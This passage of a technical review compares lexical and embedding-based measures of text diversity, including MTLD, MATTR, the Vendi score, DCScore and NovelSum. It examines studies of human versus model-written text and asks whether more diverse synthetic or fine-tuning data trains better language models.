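Studies from 2025 give opposite answers. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, by Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, compared essays by 240 people with essays by four versions of ChatGPT, each of which wrote 30 on the same exam question. After words were reduced to their dictionary forms, the model essays averaged 43.0 distinct words per 50-word window (MATTR) and the human essays 38.5. The models also scored higher on five other measures, including how evenly they used words and how far apart they repeated them. Among the human writers, neither education nor being a native speaker made a significant difference.

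*GenTREC* (2025) reports a contrary result for a collection of 96,196 documents that GPT-3.5 wrote for testing search engines. These documents had a mean MTLD of 60.0, against 77.5 for an older collection made up largely of news, and a mean HD-D of 0.74, against 0.77. The paper suggests the difference arises because many people wrote the older collection and a single model wrote the new one. That can't be the whole explanation, because these are averages of per-document scores, and adding more writers doesn't by itself make any one document more varied.

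The review in Kendro and colleagues finds that older ChatGPT models often scored below people and newer ones above them. In their own essay data, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini also scored higher than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MATTR. But GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human writers in their study and lower than those in *GenTREC*, so the age of the model isn't the only factor. Kendro and colleagues recruited people online to answer an exam question, while *GenTREC* used published documents, many by professional journalists. The indices, genres and prompts also differ between the studies. Whether models write more or less diversely than humans therefore depends heavily on which humans they are compared with, as well as on these other choices.

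*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) looked for an effect on published writing by comparing 33,020 online news articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, when many writers had access to chatbots. A list of words that suddenly became common in research abstracts after chatbots appeared, such as "delve", made up 0.23% of words in the 2018 articles and 0.35% in the 2024 articles, so language models probably had some influence on the later articles.

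Mean MTLD rose from 214 to 255. Random halves of the same year's articles differed by only about 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet MATTR and Maas hardly changed, and Fitterer and colleagues concluded that there was no clear change in diversity. They speculate that writing assistants replaced repeated words with alternatives, such as "and" with "as well as". That example can't explain the rise, because they removed common words like "and" and "as" before scoring.

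The change in MTLD may have other explanations. Without common words, the articles averaged about 286 words in 2018 and 326 in 2024, so a typical article completed little more than one factor and its score depended heavily on the estimate for the leftover words. A few articles with very little repetition could also have raised the mean. The change may also be real, and the measures may disagree because MTLD at these scores reacts to repeats more than 200 words apart, which MATTR with a 50-word window misses. Comparing median MTLD scores on articles of equal length would help separate these explanations.

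### Varied texts that resemble one another

All three studies average the scores of individual texts, so none of these figures shows whether the texts resemble one another. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that such measures can detect a loss of diversity across a large corpus. The explanation raised at the start, that models avoid repeating themselves within a text but repeat themselves from one text to the next, may therefore still be true.

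Hamilton and Mimno collected stories from four small models from 2025 and 2026. Each model answered five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times per request. The word "keeper" appears in 48.1% of the stories and "Elias" in 26.5%, and 49.1% combine a name, a profession and a place from a list of only 61 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

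This would hardly affect a per-text score. The stories average 640 words, and those with a lighthouse use the word about four times each, which is normal for a story set in one. In contemporary novels, "lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words. At that rate, fewer than 0.4% of 640-word passages would contain it, but about half of the models' stories do.

Hamilton and Mimno didn't compute a within-text score, so their stories can't confirm the first half of the explanation. The explanation doesn't fit older models well. In the news data of Shaib and colleagues, GPT-4's summaries had a lower MATTR than the human-written ones (0.853 against 0.875) and overlapped more with one another, so they were less diverse both within and across texts.

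The documents in *GenTREC* are less varied individually, but grouping them by subject with software gave 945 topics, compared with an average of 927 in equally large samples of the human collection. This is almost the reverse of the expected pattern. Much of the variety in topics came from the prompts. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 100 subtopics of each of 300 search topics, requested a separate document for every subtopic, and added almost 60,000 documents on random subjects.

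In their pilot study, the way the documents were generated strongly affected how similar they were. When GPT-3.5 wrote all the documents in one continuing conversation, the median similarity between two documents was 0.125, and the closest pair scored 0.977, which is nearly a copy. Starting a new conversation for each document reduced these figures to 0.055 and 0.202.

How similar a model's texts are to one another depends partly on how people prompt it. Thousands of answers to one short request can look alike even when the model can cover hundreds of topics. The essays from Kendro and colleagues would allow a fairer test, since each ChatGPT version and each of eight groups of people wrote 30 essays on the same question. Counting the types in each group's 30 pooled essays, all cut to the same length, would show whether the models' advantage within single essays also holds across essays.

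## What do word-based measures miss, and do embedding-based measures catch it?

Word-based measures compare strings of letters, so two strings count as different even if they mean the same thing, and a typo counts as much as a rare word. Embedding-based measures instead compare texts by a model's representation of their meaning.

### Where wording and content come apart

Word-based measures count rewording as new content, so the paraphrase set looked as varied as ordinary prose. They also count noise as richness, so the random-word set got the best score on most measures. Debris from web pages also raises scores. A footer that lists 500 different product codes has a type-token ratio (TTR) of 1, which no well-written page of that length can reach.

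*Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) computes MTLD and MATTR for several sources, after joining the texts from each source into one stream. Twitter scores highest, with an MTLD of 252 and a MATTR of 0.88. Tweets average 21 tokens, so 252 tokens cover about 12 tweets. Each tweet may introduce a new subject, but also usernames, links and odd spellings, and the score doesn't show how much of the diversity comes from each.

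The lowest scores in the same comparison (6.2 and 0.09) belong to a collection of five-word phrases from books. The paper attributes these scores to the phrases' short, fixed length. But a MATTR of 0.09 with a 50-token window means four or five different words per window, as if each window held ten copies of one phrase. The file probably lists each phrase many times in a row, in which case the score reflects the file's layout rather than the diversity of words in the books.

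Texts that share a narrow vocabulary can also differ in meaning. "Every number has a larger prime" is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, while "Every prime has a larger number" is trivial. Both sentences use the same six words, so their pooled distinct-1 is 6/12, the same as for two copies of either one. In code, `return a + b` and `return a - b` become identical if a program removes punctuation before counting. Filtering out texts with low TTR or MTLD from a mixed corpus would remove mathematics and code before gibberish.

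### Scores depend on the language and the tokenizer

Grammar can inflate a diversity score. French has four forms of "the" alone, and the French stories Treffers-Daller studied lost about a quarter of their MTLD when she reduced words to their dictionary forms. This change also made HD-D and Maas better at distinguishing her three groups of speakers, who were first-year students, final-year students and native speakers. The share of variation that the groups explained rose from 59% to 68% for HD-D and from 36% to 43% for Maas, but stayed at 35% for MTLD.

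She also cites an unpublished study in which Arabic-speaking children aged three to five had D scores above 200. In another study, English-speaking children aged seven to fourteen averaged between 40 and 73, and none scored above 106. The younger children are unlikely to have much larger vocabularies than the older ones, so most of the gap probably comes from Arabic's many word forms.

Grammar affects scores in many other languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, build long words by adding suffixes that each tend to carry one grammatical feature. The Turkish "arabaları", for example, consists of "araba" (car), a plural suffix and one more ending. Such languages tend to have more unique words and therefore a higher TTR and MATTR, as Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) explain in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*.

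Some researchers use these ratios to measure grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) computes TTR, Guiraud's index and MATTR on translations of the same sentences to estimate how complex each language's word forms are. The content is the same in every language, so differences in the scores mostly reflect grammar and spelling. Poelman and colleagues propose another indicator, the number of different subwords that occur next to each subword. They also warn that sorting languages into broad groups, such as agglutinative and non-agglutinative, hides differences within each group.

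Spaces can also distort word-based measures. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) points out that languages differ in how many space-separated words they use for the same information. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, is usually written without spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces would treat whole Khmer phrases as single words, and since few phrases recur, the TTR would be close to 1.

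Subword tokenizers can instead lower the score. If a tokenizer has few entries for a language, it breaks words into short fragments that recur constantly. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) measured a corpus of Cham, a minority language of Vietnam and Cambodia, with a standard multilingual tokenizer and with an extended version. The extended version raised MATTR by 13%, from 0.367 to 0.414, on the same text. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that lexical diversity makes languages harder to model mainly when the tokenizer splits words badly.

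Some tokenizers split certain languages into much smaller pieces than other languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares the number of tokens in 997 English sentences with the number in their translations. It identifies Hindi, Bangla and Urdu as widely spoken but poorly tokenized.

One of the paper's results looks like an error. T5's tokenizer appears to encode Chinese five times more efficiently than English, although Google built it from English, German, French and Romanian text. The paper's explanation is that T5's vocabulary presumably contains many Chinese characters. More likely, the tokenizer replaces each run of unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" marker, which would make any Chinese dataset look extremely repetitive.

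Scores are therefore comparable only within one language, and only if the same program has split the text.

### How embedding-based measures work

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A diversity measure then summarises the similarities of all pairs of texts in one number.

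**Mean pairwise distance** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. It is the embedding version of mean pairwise ROUGE-L, except that a higher value means more diversity.

**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many different texts a dataset effectively contains. A program puts the similarities of n texts in an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues, λ. These add up to 1 and show how the data is spread over independent directions:

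Vendi = exp(−Σ λ · ln λ)

If all texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If n texts are entirely unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

**DCScore** comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (a different team from the one behind Self-BLEU). It treats every text as its own category. For each text, it converts the similarities to all texts, itself included, into probabilities that add up to 1, and keeps the probability that the text belongs to its own category. The score is the sum of these probabilities:

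DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of texts i and j, and τ is a setting that controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

The table shows all three applied to datasets of 1,000 texts, assuming that unrelated texts have a similarity of 0 and that any two texts in the paraphrase set have a similarity of about 0.8.

| Dataset | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | DCScore, τ = 1 | DCScore, τ = 0.05 |
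|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied set | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated texts, 100 copies each | 0.90 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 500 unrelated texts, two copies each | 0.999 | 500 | 2.7 | 500 |
| Paraphrase set | 0.20 | at most 6 | 1.2 | about 50 |

Like other pairwise averages, mean pairwise distance can be high even when 99% of a dataset is copies. The Vendi score gives the effective number of different texts, so comparing it with the dataset's size shows how much of the dataset is redundant.

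The paraphrase set is much less diverse than a set of unrelated texts by all three measures, but not by any word-based measure. For comparison, *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a free Python package for such measures, reports a Vendi score of 90 and a mean pairwise distance of 0.81 for 1,000 lines of news.

But the result depends on my assumed similarity of 0.8 being about right.

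If the model did not link boiling points to lukewarm tea in the Andes, and the average similarity were only 0.5, the Vendi score could be as high as 55.

With cosine similarity, the Vendi score also can't exceed the number of values in each embedding. If the embedding model produces 384 numbers per text, the score is at most 384, even for a million unrelated texts.

DCScore depends heavily on τ. Zhu and colleagues say it ranges from 1 to n for a set of n texts, but with cosine similarity and τ set to 1, even a large set of unrelated texts scores only about 2.7. They say they used those settings, yet they report scores of about 10 for sets of ten texts, which those settings can't produce. Their program probably used raw inner products, which can be much larger than 1. Published DCScores are therefore hard to compare unless the papers give the exact calculation.

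### DCScore against distinct-n

To test DCScore, Zhu and colleagues had two Llama 2 models write film reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Each dataset had 100 texts, ten per prompt. They correlated each measure with the temperature, assuming that higher temperatures produce more diverse text. Two models, two tasks and two kinds of prompt (with and without an example) gave eight correlations per measure.

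| Measure | Spearman correlation with temperature (range over eight settings) |
|---|---|
| Distinct-n, five-word sequences | 0.970 to 0.994 |
| Vendi score | 0.982 to 0.996 |
| DCScore | 0.978 to 0.997 |
| K-means inertia | −0.114 to 0.969 |

K-means inertia is the sum of squared distances between the embeddings and the centres of their clusters. DCScore beats distinct-n, which counts five-word sequences, in seven of the eight settings, but never by more than about 0.012.

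Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a response. If they are right, varying temperature is also a poor way to test whether a measure captures meaning. Zhu and colleagues didn't run a test that varied only the content.

To test DCScore against human judgement, researchers had three people compare sets of five texts written at six temperatures, then ranked the sets by how often each was judged more diverse. The ranking's correlation was 0.79 to 0.90 with DCScore, depending on the task and prompt, and 0.92 to 0.98 with temperature. When texts began with the same words, the raters tended to disregard the openings, but DCScore counted them.

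The paper's introduction says that DCScore agrees with people better than the baselines do, but the paper doesn't compare the baselines with the human rankings. Distinct-n follows temperature so closely that it might have agreed with the raters just as well.

Whether DCScore or the Vendi score runs faster depends on the similarity function. On 64,000 film-review sentences, DCScore took 112 seconds with inner products and the Vendi score took 76. With a more elaborate function, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449.

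### A benchmark of 21 measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled. Every dataset had 10,000 items, and each series of five datasets varied only one of Stirling's three properties:

- For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50.
- For balance, the spread over 50 categories ranged from perfectly even to one category with half of the items and four more with another 30%.
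- For disparity, 50 categories came from between 10 and 50 broader groups. Fifty topics from ten related fields differ less than fifty topics from fifty fields.

Each series had two versions. One used artificial points in space, with no text or embedding model. The other used sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories, and a small embedding model called MiniLM. Each experiment was run five times to check whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order.

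On the artificial points, six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three properties with little variation between repetitions. On Wikipedia sentences, none did. Mean pairwise distance, a common choice in NLP, fell to about half its earlier average, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. These were the best measures of each type on Wikipedia:

| Measure | What it computes | Average correlation |
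|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | How even each text's distances to all the others are | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia | Squared distances to the centres of 200 clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different texts | 0.77 |

Disparity was the hardest property to detect, and no measure responded to only one property. A higher score could therefore mean that a dataset covers more topics or that it covers the same topics more evenly.

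A manual check of 750 sentences found that 18% didn't match their topic labels. One sentence about an inventor's studies in Dresden was labelled "Prisons" because the inventor's metal detector is used in prisons. The mismatch rate was similar across the levels, so the errors probably made the test harder without favouring any dataset.

Graph entropy depends only on the relative distances between texts, so halving every distance leaves the score unchanged. For each text, it divides the distances to all other texts by their sum and computes the entropy of the results, then adds up these entropies. If the paraphrases are all about equally far apart, they score close to the maximum, as high as 1,000 texts on unrelated subjects. The benchmark could not reveal this flaw. Every dataset in it had at least ten categories, so none resembled a set that repeats one idea.

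The scores are also hard to interpret. For 1,000 texts, the maximum is 1,000 × ln 999, or about 6,907. In the *emb-diversity* paper, Su and colleagues started with 1,000 lines of news and replaced some of them with lines from other sources.

| Sources | Vendi score | Graph entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News, scientific abstracts | 138 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
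| News, abstracts, GitHub | 179 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| News, abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 203 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

The Vendi score more than doubles, while graph entropy changes by less than 0.1% and falls at the first step. The benchmark checked only the order of the datasets, not the size of the differences between them. The Vendi score is the safer choice for checking whether a synthetic dataset keeps repeating one idea. It ranked second to graph entropy on average over three embedding models and takes much less computation.

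### What the embedding leaves out

An embedding-based score can only reflect differences that its embedding model represents. Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model trained to represent meaning and another trained to represent style.

| | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
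| Mean pairwise distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The human and model-written essays are equally diverse in meaning, but the human essays are about four times as far apart in style. A researcher who used only the usual meaning-based embeddings would miss that the models all write alike. Style embeddings can miss differences in meaning too. When the benchmark used a style model, the measures could not put sets of Wikipedia topics in the right order.

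The same measure can also give different results with two models that both represent meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with the larger Qwen3, and strong only on balance with E5. Graph entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3.

Embedding-based measures can also miss differences between long texts, because most embedding models accept only a fixed number of tokens and drop the rest. A model with a limit of 256 subwords would process less than half of a 500-word essay, so 1,000 essays with the same long introduction could look like copies. The *emb-diversity* package can split long texts into chunks and combine their embeddings, but combining them may blur differences between essays that cover several subjects. The benchmark's sentences had at most 300 characters, so its rankings may not hold for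 longer texts.

Embeddings don't solve the problem of noise either. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's study of commonsense sentences, embedding-based scores handled nonsense better than word-based ones, but a model trained on real prose may not represent the random-word set reliably. These tests also don't show whether embeddings separate Euclid's theorem from its trivial reversal, since they used reviews, stories and encyclopedia sentences.

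Nguyen and Ploeger add that embeddings may be less accurate for some dialects and topics than for others. They also point out that a pairwise score shows how similar the texts are but not what is missing, so it gives a dataset builder little idea of what to collect next. A vocabulary count is cruder, but the builder can look up which words are absent.

### Saying which diversity is meant

Researchers often call a dataset diverse without saying in what respect, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper "Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It." Nguyen and Ploeger agree, and ask researchers to define diversity in each study and explain why their measure fits that definition.

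Without a shared definition of diversity, claims about it can be misleading or hard to settle. One study used the term "instruction diversity" but measured only differences in meaning, so readers could assume the result covered more than it did. The developers of a test for language models described it as covering "a diverse range of text genres", while later critics called it "hardly diverse", and neither side could settle the disagreement without a shared definition.

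They also borrow a check from the social sciences, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as self-esteem. The check is that a good measure should separate groups already known to differ. The four test sets apply it to word-based measures, and the 2026 benchmark applies it to embedding-based ones.

Following this advice would make many claims narrower. For example, "Our 50,000 instructions are diverse" might become "our instructions cover more topics than Alpaca's, by the Vendi score with this embedding model, on samples of equal size". A reader could check that claim and would know that it doesn't cover style or wording.

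## Do higher scores go with better training data?

Dataset builders measure diversity because they expect varied data to train better models. In AttrPrompt, the synthetic datasets with larger vocabularies trained more accurate classifiers, but they also covered more subjects. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly. Some score many datasets for diversity, train a model on each, and correlate the scores with the models' performance. Others use a diversity score to choose training data, then compare the resulting models with models trained on randomly chosen data.

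### Fifty-three instruction datasets

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, took the first approach. They pooled about 396,000 examples from three collections of chatbot conversations (ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM) and drew sets of 10,000 from the pool in ways that should produce different levels of diversity:

- Random sets gave a baseline.
- K-center-greedy repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen, as measured by embeddings.
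- K-means sorts the examples into clusters and takes the same number from each.
- Repr Filter accepts a random example only if it is not too similar to any chosen one.
- QDIT adds the examples that best represent the whole pool.
- The duplicate sets contain between one and 5,000 different examples, copied until there are 10,000.

They also drew random sets from single sources, including Alpaca and Dolly. Altogether they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (single requests) and MT-bench (longer conversations). The researchers standardised the two results and added them, so a performance score of 0 is average.

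This table gives the correlation of each measure with performance, averaging Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Mean pairwise distance (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Facility location (how well the set represents the pool) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
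| NovelSum (their new measure) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

All the measures below the first two rows of the table use embeddings. Judging by the table, lexical diversity is slightly harmful. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical measures can't distinguish instruction datasets, because nearly all such data uses a wide vocabulary.

Another explanation is that the study computed TTR (on 30 random tokens) and vocd-D for each example, then averaged them over the dataset. Per-example scores can't detect copying between examples. The copied set, one example repeated 10,000 times, had the highest TTR (0.887) and vocd-D (121) of any dataset in the study. Duplicate sets made up 24 of the LLaMA datasets and 10 of the Qwen datasets, so they strongly affect the correlations.

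The paper gives both scores and performance for nine kinds of dataset without added copies. Across those nine, the Pearson correlation between TTR and performance is 0.86 for LLaMA and 0.08 for Qwen, so it is no longer negative. The LLaMA figure overstates the relationship because it leaves out sets made of the most outlying examples, which performed well despite a very low TTR. It also depends on Alpaca and Dolly, which had low TTRs and produced weak models, possibly because their answers are worse. NovelSum correlates strongly with performance even without the copied sets, at 0.97 for LLaMA and 0.91 for Qwen on the same nine.

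The study therefore shows that averaged per-text scores are poor predictors. It doesn't test pooled TTR, distinct-n, Self-BLEU or the compression ratio, all of which respond to copying.

Some embedding-based measures also mishandled the copies. Ten examples repeated 1,000 times each had a mean pairwise distance of 0.589, slightly higher than the 0.578 for 10,000 different WizardLM examples. The Vendi score ranked the copied sets sensibly. It can't exceed the number of texts, but the published values run into the millions, apparently because the program didn't divide the similarities by the size of the dataset. Dividing the published values by 10,000 gives about 1 for the single copied example, 7 for ten examples, 50 for 100 examples and 1,600 for a random LLaMA set. The correlations are unaffected because every set has the same size.

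### How NovelSum works

NovelSum gives each example a novelty score and adds the scores up. The novelty of example i is:

v(i) = Σⱼ (1/rankᵢⱼ) × √σⱼ × dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every other example j in the dataset. The distance dᵢⱼ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings of i and j, and rankᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the nearest neighbour of i, 2 if it is second nearest, and so on. Near neighbours count most, so a few very distant clusters aren't enough to give a dataset a high score.

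The factor σⱼ is 1 divided by the total distance from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the full pool. It makes distances count for more in crowded regions. The reasoning is that a model can learn different things from two maths problems or two pieces of code with very similar embeddings.

The score is sensitive to these choices. On the LLaMA datasets, dropping the rank weights cuts the correlation from 0.97 to 0.55, and using σⱼ instead of its square root cuts it to 0.76. Yang and colleagues compared the settings on the same datasets that gave the 0.97, so the 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer estimate of the correlation.

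The researchers also used NovelSum to select data, repeatedly adding the most novel example until they had 10,000. A LLaMA model trained on these examples scored 78.1 on AlpacaEval and 6.47 on MT-bench, against 75.5 and 6.18 for random selection. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers chose data to raise the score and then measured the outcome. The selected examples had a slightly lower average TTR than random ones (0.862 against 0.870). They may also have been longer or harder, and either could have improved the model's results.

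### Removing repeated text

Models trained on extremely repetitive data performed worse than models trained on random examples. LLaMA's performance was −1.35 after training on 100 examples copied 100 times each, and 1.20 after training on 10,000 random examples. For Qwen, the figures were −0.43 and 0.87. But Qwen did no better on 10,000 different Dolly examples (−0.49) than on the 100 copied ones, so for Qwen the source of the data mattered about as much as the copying.

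Repetition in web data is milder. Wu (2026) reports in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* that 3% to 14% of tokens in web-crawl datasets appear in near-identical form in several documents. The 2021 experiments by Lee and colleagues remain the classic evidence for removing such repetition. Their models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. They also found that more than 4% of the validation examples in standard datasets overlapped with the training data, so a low loss on those examples partly reflected memorisation. Pipelines for open pretraining data, such as those of FineWeb2 and Olmo 3, now routinely remove near-copies.

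Deduplication raises any pooled diversity score and improves the training data, but raising the score further may not help. Removing a copy makes room for text the model hasn't seen, whereas picking the documents with the highest distinct-n favours rare strings, which include errors and lists as well as good prose.

### Training models on model-written text

Worries about diversity in synthetic data grew after experiments that trained models on their predecessors' output. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on human-written text for three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. They used the tuned model to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on it, and repeated this for six rounds.

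All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more diverse. The syntactic score is the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and the semantic score is the average distance between their embeddings.

| Task | Text from | TTR | distinct-3 | 1 − Self-BLEU | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Humans | 7.36 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
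| | Round 1 | 5.99 | 68.5 | 74.6 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Round 6 | 3.66 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Humans | 3.09 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | Round 1 | 2.06 | 48.3 | 64.2 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Round 6 | 1.69 | 29.5 | 57.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Humans | 2.23 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| | Round 1 | 0.84 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Round 6 | 0.61 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

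The wording became much more repetitive while the semantic score hardly changed. For example, many real abstracts end with a link to the paper's code, and after a few rounds the models were adding link after link.

Guo and colleagues write that diversity fell fastest for stories, the most creative task, which is true of syntax but not of wording. Between rounds 1 and 6, distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. Most of the loss in stories came in round 1, when the model had trained only on human text, so that loss reflects how the model writes and how the researchers sampled from it more than any effect of synthetic training data.

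In two further experiments on stories, discarding the 20% of synthetic texts that a grammar classifier rated worst made the decline in diversity steeper, and mixing in new human text each round helped only a little. The study measured the variety of the output, not how well the models did their tasks, so it can't show whether low-diversity data trains worse models.

Newer models may not show the same symptoms. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compared 120 outputs per model and domain with matching human texts, and the models' mean MTLD was higher in all 72 comparisons. Some of the gap may come from short human texts, but for emails, where lengths were similar, mean MTLD was still 107 to 150 for the models and 101.5 for people. Checking synthetic data with per-text MTLD alone would miss repeated openings. Mistral Large scored 91.2 on the benchmark's measure of them,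 though its MTLD was middling among the models.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), Zhu, Lin and colleagues varied the diversity of synthetic data and measured its effect on training. They built seven versions of a question-answering set and seven of a story-completion set. They made the question set less diverse by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, and varied the number of topics in the story prompts. They measured diversity by distinct-5, fine-tuned three models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured the models' loss on human-written test examples. A lower loss means the model predicts the examples better.

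In the main experiment, more diverse synthetic data generally gave a lower loss. Human data still beat every synthetic version, including story sets with a higher distinct-5 than the human stories. This is probably because the synthetic stories didn't resemble the human ones. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between the human and synthetic distributions, was between 2.5 and 3.0 for stories, rising with diversity, and about 0.01 for questions.

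Other results were mixed. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with different amounts of data, the smallest model got worse as diversity rose, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined. Replacing as little as 10% of a human dataset with synthetic data raised the loss. But adding synthetic questions to only 2,204 human ones helped. For the 1-billion-parameter model, adding more helped until about 80% of the data was synthetic, and less diverse synthetic questions helped more.

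### Choosing fine-tuning data for variety

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled more of the other variables in *From Macro to Micro*. They collected 117,000 requests and had a single model write a new response to each one, so differences in who wrote the responses couldn't explain the results. Then they built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples with few or many topics, tags (labels a model assigned to parts of a text) or token types. They counted only tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in the data, which leaves out very common words like "the" and most names and typos.

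They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set, and a judge model compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means a tie. The table shows how many points the fitted line rises or falls from the least diverse set to the most diverse.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in requests | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
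| Tags in requests | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Token types in requests | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics in responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags in responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Token types in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

A wider vocabulary in the responses helped more than anything else, while a wider vocabulary in the requests did harm, so a single lexical score for both would hide this difference. Li and colleagues point out that a model learns during fine-tuning by predicting the responses, so their wording matters directly. They suggest that requests benefit from familiar patterns that the model can learn to recognise.

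Length may explain part of the gain, because responses with more token types are usually longer and the sets had the same number of examples. Judge models also often favour longer answers.

Selecting text for vocabulary coverage also helped in translation. *SMOL* (2025), a project that commissioned professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, first tested ways to choose which sentences to translate. One method, token set-cover, chooses sentences that together contain as many different tokens as possible. A model fine-tuned on this selection scored 31.7 on chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation, compared with 30.5 for a random selection. Two methods that combined diversity with quality, one using n-grams and the other embeddings, did worse than set-cover and hurt performance.

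### Ordering pretraining data by MTLD

Several teams have used lexical scores to order a model's training texts rather than select them. This is called curriculum learning, and it usually puts the easiest texts first. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) treated texts with a low MTLD as easy. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of English web text and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. Scoring all that text by MTLD cost $1.40.

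| Schedule | Result against random order |
|---|---|
| Sorted from low to high MTLD | best accuracy 1.8% higher, reached in 17.9% fewer steps |
| Mixed difficulty, from low to high MTLD within each tenth of training | worse than random for part of training |
| Same schedule, using compression ratio | best accuracy 2.2% higher |
| Sorted by MTLD, then 10 billion more tokens in random order | up to 3.5% higher |

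Sorting first still helped in larger tests. The gain was about 2% for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and 3.1% when the small model's training continued to 100 billion tokens. However, one small model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19% on ARC-Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the averaged accuracy was noise.

In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the texts that the MTLD-sorted model had seen by the time it performed best, and trained a new model on them. The new model beat the random baseline but not the sorted model. The sorted model had started with the lowest-MTLD texts, so the shuffled data lacked the highest-MTLD ones. Leaving out the most lexically diverse texts therefore improved the model.

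Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted The Pile by three word-based scores, including verb variation, which measures the variety of verbs. The top-ranked texts included keyword lists and lists of verbs. The highest MTLD scores in web text may also belong to low-quality text of this kind.

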